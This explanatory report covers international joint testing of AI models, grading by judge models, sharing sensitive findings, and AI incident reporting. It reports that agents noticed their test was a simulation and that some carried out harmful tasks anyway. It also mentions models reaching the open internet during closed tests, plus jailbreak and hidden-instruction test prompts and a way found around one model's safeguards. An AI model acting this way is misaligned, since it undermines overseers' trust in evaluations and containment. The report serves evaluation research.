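The members took most of their test questions from public collections. The second exercise had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to make a model override its instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The third exercise tested each model on 156 tasks per language. Few public tests for agents existed, so the team rewrote some chatbot questions as instructions, turning "how can I do this" into "do this for me". It also wrote imitation tools, such as a mock search function,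 so that no agent could send a real email or move real money.

Agents sometimes noticed that the test environment was artificial, at least twice for one model and five times for the other in English alone. A few carried out a harmful task while remarking that it was only a simulation. Recognizing a simulation may make an agent behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use, and the pass rate does not show which.

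Another weakness of public questions is that developers may have trained their models on them. The American institute has worked with the data company Scale AI on private tests instead. FedScoop reports that Scale AI keeps the 600 questions in their chemistry test out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests. A private test is better for measuring a new model but harder to use jointly, since any partner who receives the questions could leak them.

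### Translating and adapting

The members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts for the second exercise, usually by machine first and then with corrections from a native speaker. A literal translation can change what a test measures. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound innocent. In another prompt, the translator turned the English word "Hello" into "Helo", and the model would not translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word. A grader who looked only at the result would have recorded a difference in the model's behaviour between languages.

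Law and culture cause similar problems. Canadian staff prepared the Cantonese prompts and judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot tested nothing, because Canadian copyright in his work expired in 2016. The Telugu version of one Japanese collection was translated from English, so any mistake in the English translation passed into the Telugu.

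Models also often answered in a different language from the question. One of the two models replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. For Telugu, more than 75% of one model's answers were in English. An English answer may be safe but useless to the person who asked, and the exercise had no agreed way to score such answers.

Testing agents made translation harder because the testers had to translate software as well as text. For each language, they had to decide which parts of a tool's code a local programmer would really write in that language, and then keep the tool and the task consistent. Agents failed for reasons unrelated to safety when, for example, a task named a customer in Hindi script but the tool looked for the name in English letters. The Hindi team also replaced the Kenyan mobile money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money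 so that Indian users would recognise the scam. This was sensible, but it meant the Hindi and Kiswahili tasks were no longer quite the same test.

An agent can also look safer than it is because it fails to use its tools. Canada's Farsi team found that one model resisted malicious instructions hidden in Farsi better than those in English, but that the agents failed far more often to operate the Farsi tools. The team concluded that the agents were less able to follow the malicious instructions, not more careful about them, and expected safety in Farsi to decline as models get better at the language. If that is right, a good safety score in a low-resource language may no longer hold when the next model is released.

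### Fixing the settings

A model's answer depends on its temperature (how random the choice of each next word is), the maximum length allowed and the wording of the instructions. The pilot showed the effect of these choices on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer to check whether a model invents one. The same model scored 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness.

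None of the three had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions, with Singapore adding four worked examples. The American figure is closer to what the model can do for someone who prompts it carefully, and the British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would get. Comparing one model tested in London with another tested in Washington could therefore be misleading, because a nine-point gap between them might come entirely from the instructions.

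In July 2026 the members set out a partial solution in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide says evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria, but may vary the instructions from model to model to find out the best each can do. They should also refine the instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another. The guide suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for refining and 20–30% for the final score.

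British, EU and Australian testers deliberately varied the settings in the hacking part of the third exercise. They gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles from two public collections. Solving a puzzle usually meant exploiting a flaw to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. On the harder collection, one model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, so the model had mostly been using tokens without making progress.

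That result probably no longer holds. *Best Practice* refers evaluators to later British work in which bigger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. An institute that based its budget limit on the 2025 exercise could badly underestimate what a newer model can do.

The testers also found that temperature affected the two models differently, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which one it affected more. Their detailed results show success falling at higher temperatures for model E and hardly changing for model F. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary. The statistical analysis supports the detailed results. The error is small, but a reader who relied only on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

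### Running the tests

In the language tests, Singapore ran the models on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the answers abroad for grading. Having one operator keeps the settings the same, which removes most of the differences seen in the pilot, but it also removes the chance to discover the operator's mistakes. Japan and Australia partly restored that chance in the second exercise by repeating the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

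The hacking tests were arranged the opposite way. Three institutes first ran the same baseline to check that their systems matched, and then each varied different settings. This approach is better for members with their own computers because it divides the work and still checks it.

Even so, the test environment had faults. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These faults probably lowered the success rates, but they do not invalidate the results, because capable agents could have worked around many of them.

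The repeated attempts also exposed a weakness in the language tests. The reported results on leaks and fraud, and on safeguards in ten languages, come from one run per model and language. On the easier collection of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39. A single run would have recorded each of those puzzles as either solved or unsolved. Vij and colleagues made three trial runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough, but nobody made a similar check in Telugu or Kiswahili, where the models were least stable.

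### Grading by judge model and by people

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so evaluators would like a judge model to do it. To check the judge model, the members had people grade the same answers and counted how often the people and the model disagreed. In the second exercise, they disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and at most 5% in the other four languages. In its own section, the French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and 8% disagreement on whether they were refusals, so the 8.3% for French may not measure the same thing as the other languages' figures.

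A low disagreement rate can also make a judge look better than it is. Japanese graders examined 400 answers from each model on privacy, crime and intellectual property. The judge had accepted 40 of the 81 answers they rejected from one model, and 19 of the 30 they rejected from the other. It never rejected an answer they had accepted, so it disagreed with them on only 10% and 5% of all the answers, but it missed about half of the bad answers from the first model and nearly two thirds from the second.

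The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content. The judge often took the warning as a sign of good behaviour. In Farsi, the judge frequently missed refusals in the middle of an answer, where a polite Farsi speaker might put them. It also gave different treatment to matching requests for a story about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when the hero had an Afghan name in the Farsi version and a Western name in the English one.

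The third exercise used two judges, one of which supported only English, according to its developer. UK AISI reports that they disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the better judge disagreed with Kenyan graders on 19.5% of the better-behaved agent's results and 40.3% of the worse-behaved agent's. Using a judge like this to compare two products could mislead a buyer about how much they differ in safety, or even about which is safer.

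Judges were also sometimes stricter than people. In Japan's figures for the English tasks, people passed one agent on 66% of the tasks with a hidden instruction, while a judge passed it on only 26%. On the vague tasks, people passed the other agent 28% of the time and the judge passed it 72% of the time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a judge's overall pass rate might look accurate even if its pass rate for every type of task is wrong.

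Human grading is not a perfect standard. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and sometimes a reviewer gave a different verdict when grading the same answer again. In the second exercise, only one person graded the Farsi answers. The Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have led them to agree with the judge more often than they otherwise would have. For the third exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet.

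*Best Practice* advises evaluators to compare a judge with human graders on a representative sample before trusting it. For multilingual work, that sample has to include every language, because a judge's accuracy in English is weak evidence of its accuracy in Telugu. This check is most needed in the countries with the fewest trained graders.

### Comparing the logs

The pilot's maths test shows how sharing logs can help. All three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public test of school word problems, giving it eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. It scored 94.8% in the British test.

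The teams exchanged their code and the model's full answers and read them together. They traced the differences to the length limit, which can cut a model off before it states its result, and to the parsing step, in which a program picks the final answer out of several lines of reasoning. If either goes wrong, a correct solution counts as an error. After the teams corrected the code together, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An official who saw only the three original numbers might have blamed the model or a colleague's competence.

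Britain's score remained 1.6 points below that of the United States. British testers seem to have used different worked examples, which could explain the gap, though the Network does not say so. The correction to Singapore's score was about four times as large as this gap.

Institutes can do this only if they keep records. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators save everything the model received and produced, the judge's reasoning, the model version, the company or machine that served it and the exact version of the test code. It also recommends starting with a small run and reading the failures. Deciding how much of this material to share with partners is harder when the test concerns weapons or hacking than when it concerns school maths.

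### How large a gap has to be

In the second exercise, people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages tended to be a little lower than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15 points. A government needs to know whether chance could have produced such a gap before acting on it.

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of English prompts and 80% of translated ones. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and another set of questions would have given a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For the difference between two scores *p* and *q*, each from *n* prompts, it is:

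√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* ]

With 100 prompts in each language, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1275/100 + 0.16/100), or about 5.4 points. The 5-point gap is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. With 699 prompts in each language, the standard error falls to about 2 points. The same gap is then about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about 1% of the time.

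Three of the five harm categories had only 100 prompts each, and several languages received only part of the set, so a five-point difference in one category doesn't justify a warning. Smaller subsets are also of little use on their own. The French team found both models 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one group of privacy questions, but that group had 36 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three answers. Nine languages, five categories and two models also allow up to 90 comparisons with English, and four or five of them would exceed two standard errors by chance even if there were no real differences.

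Some results are clear despite these objections. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category, which is more than four standard errors with 100 prompts. Jailbreaking succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The two sets of prompts are translations of each other, but the formula treats them as unrelated. An evaluator can learn more by looking at the prompts on which the two languages gave different outcomes. Korea's team did this for jailbreaking and found 127 such cases in which the model's answers really differed. The attempt succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. If the languages were equally safe, the split should have been close to even. The actual split is about six standard errors away from that, so the Korean weakness is almost certainly real for those two models.

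English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best non-English language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. A government that assumes models are weakest in its own language could misdirect its effort.

The agents did much worse than the chatbots. Pass rates across the nine languages ranged from about 33% to 57% (mean 46%) for the larger, closed model and from 14% to 35% (mean 23%) for the smaller, open-weight one. In Kiswahili they were 50.6% and 19.9%, a difference of about six standard errors. But the closed model's English score, 57.1%, was only slightly more than one standard error above its Kiswahili score, so the exercise does not show that it was less safe in Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues rightly call most of their language comparisons indicative. They also warn against reading too much into the drop from the second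 exercise, which used different models and topics.

### What the 2026 guide leaves out

Drawing on the pilot, *Best Practice* advises evaluators to document every setting, report the uncertainty with each score, and compare their results with other published ones in case a faulty copy of the model has lowered their scores. It also warns that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. Any competent institute, including a new one, could follow this advice.

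The guide mostly omits the lessons of the other two exercises. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, using existing questions. It explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, the subject of the third. It also excludes how to write new tests and interpret results, and it has no section on translation, although AISI had listed testing across languages and cultures among the members' points of agreement in February 2026. An institute in a lower-resource country that wants to test a model in its own language will find more help in the reports of the 2025 exercises, which describe what went wrong.

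The members had fair reasons to keep the guide so narrow, since they agree most about automated tests and expected new evaluators to start with them. They left open which steps an evaluator with little money should drop, which is the practical question for most countries. France's institute has since published its own advice, which AISI summarises as first identifying the decision the test will inform and beginning with light checks.

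None of the three exercises was designed to test whether models will produce disinformation, but a few prompts came close. In the second exercise, one answer gave useful details for making fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, with a disclaimer attached. The answer was acceptable under the grading rules, but the Cantonese grader objected to the rule that allowed it. Another prompt, filed under a different heading, concerned an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. Both models refused in English, but one gave step-by-step help in Telugu, and the judge model accepted the answer because it ended with a note on ethics. Two prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but both cases involve the leniency towards disclaimers that misled the judge model elsewhere.

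The Network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise by early December 2026. After meeting in Seoul in July, its members planned more guidance, particularly on agents.

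## Deciding which findings to share

The pilot testers could safely share every answer the model gave to school maths problems, but few governments would share an equally complete record of a model breaking into a power company's network. According to AISI, what to share was still one of the Network members' open questions in February 2026. Canada's institute proposed an answer in July.

Institutes abroad need methods, results and warnings to check claims about a model or to protect their own country. But full publication can spoil a test, because developers may train their next model on the questions. A detailed account of a successful attack also helps other attackers. Developers may also stop cooperating if their trade secrets appear in a foreign report, which they can do in Britain because they hand over their models voluntarily.

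*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a test for the British and American institutes, which then had the closest contact with developers. An institute shares information by default if the information does not belong to a company and a leak could not help someone build a more capable model or misuse one. If the information clearly fails either condition, the institute keeps it from the Network, though perhaps not from a close ally. In doubtful cases, the decision depends on domestic priorities.

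Thurnherr argues that sharing also benefits the institutes that do it. When evaluators agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and a developer gains less by moving to a country with weak standards. But if institutes all adopt the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes.

### Five levels of sensitivity

The table combines Thurnherr's tiers with the Canadian advice and ordinary practice in software security.

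| Information | Who can usually have it | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and method | Anyone | Publication, with the model version, the settings and the evaluator's ties to the developer |
| Overall scores | Anyone after the model's release; before that, the developer and the institute that ran the test | Publication with a margin of error |
| Test questions | Partner institutes; the public sees samples | A large share stays secret |
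| Dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak or questions about nerve agents | The developer, and vetted government bodies that need them | Secure transfer |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Whoever can repair them, then those who must defend against them | Secrecy until a repair exists |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian federal department that houses the institute, argues that evaluators should start from maximum openness and justify each exception. They may withhold questions on weapons or hacking, the tricks that got testers past a model's safeguards, and enough ordinary questions to keep the test usable. They should also explain how they built and checked the withheld material, describe it in general terms and perhaps publish invented examples. Outsiders can then judge whether the test was sensible, even if they can't repeat it.

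Some information, such as the margin of error around a score or an evaluator's financial ties to the developer, can be published with almost no risk because it does not help attackers.

Deciding whether to share test questions is harder. ISED thinks that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of them, because a developer can generate imitations of any that get out. An institute without its own tests then has little to work with unless a partner trusts it with the withheld questions.

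ISED would let Network members receive jailbreak methods over secure channels. Thurnherr was more cautious, leaving detailed testing methods to case-by-case judgement. One reason for caution is that the risk of a leak grows with every recipient. If, for illustration, each of ten recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

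Governments tend to share their most sensitive material with smaller groups. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, so six of the Network's ten members, including Kenya, do not belong to it.

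### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own software first. Twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, made up the core group, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

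Anthropic argued for choosing a few large partners because their software runs everywhere. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fix by one of these companies can protect a hospital in a country with no partner, if the hospital installs the update. Anthropic also expected other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which made a head start valuable.

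Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A published repair gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, so countries whose public bodies are slow to install updates may be in more danger just after a repair is published than before.

Britain's institute had the preview in April and published an evaluation. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about the model. Only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model directly.

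On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a partial list from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list includes no African or Latin American country.

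The kind of organisation that gets access matters, as well as its country. Canada's national cybersecurity agency gained access, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, but Anthropic gave access mostly to operators and suppliers of critical infrastructure. A power company can use the model to fix its own systems, but it has no duty to tell its government what the model can do. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls such information critical for regulators and officials. Those without access had to rely on Anthropic's account and on outside work such as the British evaluation.

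Access was also easy to lose. The American order of 12 June covered two newer models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to join Glasswing, while some American companies kept the older preview. About 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back before any foreign one did. To settle the matter, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and information about jailbreaks.

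The order may discourage people from reporting weaknesses. After Amazon warned the authorities about a flaw in a safeguard, foreign users lost access to the model, so researchers outside the United States may hesitate to report other flaws.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. After months of talks, ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter in which the British institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the new model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka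 Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list all the models.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more of the same, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Such a law might work in a market too large for developers to leave, but it would not help if the developer's own government forbade the export. Britain was deciding what to pass on to others when Thurnherr wrote in March 2025, but eighteen months later it was asking for access itself.

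### The cryptographic findings of December

On 2 December 2026, three US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods.

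These findings are unpatched weaknesses that take unusually long to fix. A company can often repair a software flaw in weeks, but when the mathematics is weak, every bank, ministry and telephone maker has to replace the method itself. That takes years, so the findings have to stay secret much longer.

Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures. No deployed system used HAWK (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026), so the announcement warned people against adopting it without endangering anyone.

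In December, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give the details yet, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The US agencies did not name the algorithms. Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that German and British authorities issued their own calls to upgrade the next day. It is not publicly known whether the US government had shown them the findings.

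The secrecy also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published four papers on a quantum attack against some of the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which governments recommend as replacements. The attack is theoretical, and the cryptographer Chris Peikert said it would need a computer the size of a galaxy, according to Alliancy's *Washington et Berlin appellent à migrer d'urgence vers un chiffrement*. OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to this attack and did not affect the new standards. Until then, an official in Accra or Lima could reasonably have wondered whether the replacements were broken too. The two companies could probably have said on the first day that the new standards were unaffected, without helping an attacker.

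The companies' own timetable suggests how serious the danger is. Both had planned to move to the new standards several years from now, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. The EU plans to protect its high-risk systems by the end of 2030. A government that cannot see the findings might do well to adopt the companies' date for its most sensitive systems, especially since, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries already collect encrypted data to decode later.

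The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the agency did not immediately respond to questions. The companies appear to be continuing, and they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

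Recent events support that view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and two teams broke HAWK by different mathematical routes. All of them used American models, though, so they are weaker evidence about how soon a foreign rival would do the same. A defender of the NSA's request could also reply that even a year's delay helps when the replacement takes several years, but that argument is weaker if only two companies pause. Goldwasser's reasoning also implies that if rivals will soon find the same weaknesses, keeping friendly governments uninformed protects very little and delays their response.

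### Reporting incidents across borders

Unlike evaluations of what a model might do, incident reports record what AI systems have already done. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. Thurnherr listed definitions like these among the easiest things to share, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing will need such a definition.

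The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which opened in 2023, uses software to search news articles for harm involving AI, group reports of the same event and sort them by type. This method is cheap, needs no government's permission and works well for events that journalists notice, such as a lawsuit, a fatal crash or a deepfake of a famous politician.

The OECD's AI incident monitor works badly where reporters cover few incidents. The OECD built it on a feed of English-language news, so a scam that only a Hausa radio station covered would probably not appear. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud strikes 1,000 people in each of two countries, and that reporters write about one case in 50 in the first and one in 1,000 in the second. The monitor would show 20 incidents in the first country and one in the second. A low count can therefore mean that a country has few incidents, few reporters, or news in a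 language the monitor doesn't cover, and using the totals to decide where help should go would favor countries with more news coverage.

Translation would recover some of the missing cases, but not those that victims keep private, as many targets of sexual deepfakes do, or those that happen inside companies. Before Anthropic published its review, for example, reporters could not have counted the four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

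In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, only some of them compulsory, such as what happened, what harm followed and which system was involved. A shared format makes a fraud report from Nairobi comparable with one from Seoul, and lets a regulator submit a case that no newspaper covered. It does not oblige anyone to report. Bengio and colleagues list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their research priorities, which suggests that much remains to be worked out.

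Reports also differ in sensitivity. Thurnherr would keep detailed accounts of break-ins at AI companies away from the Network, because they could show a thief how to steal a model, but thinks shorter versions might circulate. Evidence of disinformation campaigns is sensitive for another reason, since it often contains personal data. For a lower-resource country, the most useful reports are probably ordinary ones that contain few secrets. Mobile money operators, police stations and consumer agencies already record complaints of fraud. An official could copy those involving AI into the common form, but even a careful count would be too low because victims often cannot tell that a voice or message was AI-generated.

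## Writing a scientific assessment that many governments accept

Governments that cannot see AI developers' confidential findings can still read two public reviews of what scientists know about AI. The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the UN's scientific panel published its first findings in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

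A government accepts such an assessment when it sees a fair account of the evidence, even if it dislikes the policies that might follow. The two projects take mostly the same steps to earn that acceptance.

| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit; Britain commissions it | General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 |
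| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and more than 30 writers; governments name advisers | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Control over the text | The writers | The members |
| Review | Outside specialists, then advisers, companies and civil society | For the first report, negotiation among members over about six weeks |
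| Disagreement | Writers describe it; contributors need not agree | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
| Publication | January 2025, two updates later that year, February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first brief in September, full report in 2027 |
| Presentation | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

### Mandate and subject

The British government commissioned the Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). The report needed no treaty or UN vote, so work could start quickly and the scope is easy to change. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright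 and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. That leaves more room for questions such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But a country with no frontier developer can do more about a biased lending system or careless handling of personal data than about a model's knowledge of pathogens.

Even the broader 2025 edition, at nearly 300 pages, drew criticism for being too narrow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the report dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, which usually ignore the setting in which people use a system. The 2026 edition partly addresses this objection with a section on societal resilience.

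The UN panel took longer to set up because every member state had a say. An advisory body proposed it in September 2024, and governments committed to it that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. They took eleven more months to settle the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The panel must summarize existing research every year without prescribing policy, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need.

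The resolution also confines the panel to the non-military domain. The members therefore left out autonomous weapons, and they consider chemical and biological misuse only outside the military, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen. Many states would probably have refused to let outside scientists examine their weapons, so the exclusion may have been necessary to adopt the text without a vote. It also means the panel cannot supply evidence on human control of military AI, one of the few subjects on which the United States and China have reported an understanding.

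### Choosing the authors

Governments influence the Safety Report mainly through its advisory panel, to which 29 countries each nominated one member. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not.

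The writers are a less varied group. Bengio and colleagues list 33 of them below the chair, many of whom work at American or British institutions. One works at Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, and none lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The UN chose its authors by open competition, and governments argued over the rules. Under a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), the secretary-general would consider nominations from member states, and at most two members could share a nationality. The draft did not mention developing countries. A draft of 17 July (United Nations, 2025) mentioned candidates from developing countries, but it dropped the reference to governments' nominations and limited members by affiliation instead of nationality. The adopted text mentions developing countries, gives weight to governments' nominations and allows no more than two members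 of the same nationality or affiliation.

There were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places, about 65 for each. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and the secretary-general sent the Assembly a single list. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The list gives members' nationalities but not their workplaces, so having a Senegalese or Nigerian member does not necessarily mean that a university in Senegal or Nigeria is involved.

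The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and accused the organisation of trying to regulate or stifle technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. That charge is weak, because the panel has no regulatory power and makes no recommendations. The Inquirer reports that Washington also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that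 it found the selection of members "nontransparent". The last objection has some merit. The criteria and the call for candidates were public, but an outsider would struggle to check how UN officials had ranked 2,600 people against those criteria.

The timing of the American objection is also odd. The United States let the panel's terms pass without a vote at the meeting that created the panel in August 2025. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows.

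Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, but they can still face pressure at home.

### Control over the text

Governments cannot rewrite either document. The Safety Report's advisers give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The UN has no power to review or approve the panel's findings, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

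Staff and money are less visible channels of influence. Nine of the 14 people in the Safety Report's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright. UN officials run the panel's secretariat, and its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. There is no public evidence that any of them changed a finding. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), written by a Chinese academic centre, nevertheless points out that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for most bodies meant to serve the global South. It argues that their support should bring shared ownership as well as an agenda.

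Bengio's double role is another reason for caution. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. Their experience probably helped the panel work quickly, but because of this overlap, a minister should not treat agreement between the two documents as two fully independent opinions.

### Reviewing drafts and handling disagreement

The Safety Report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The combined draft then goes to the governments' nominees, the senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in 2026, as did the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. Company reviewers can correct technical errors, but they have an interest in how the writers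 describe their employers' products.

The UN panel had much less time. Ressa told reporters that the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. The report shows some signs of haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous", and the summary mislabels the sample behind its supercomputer figures. Outside reviewers would probably have caught both errors.

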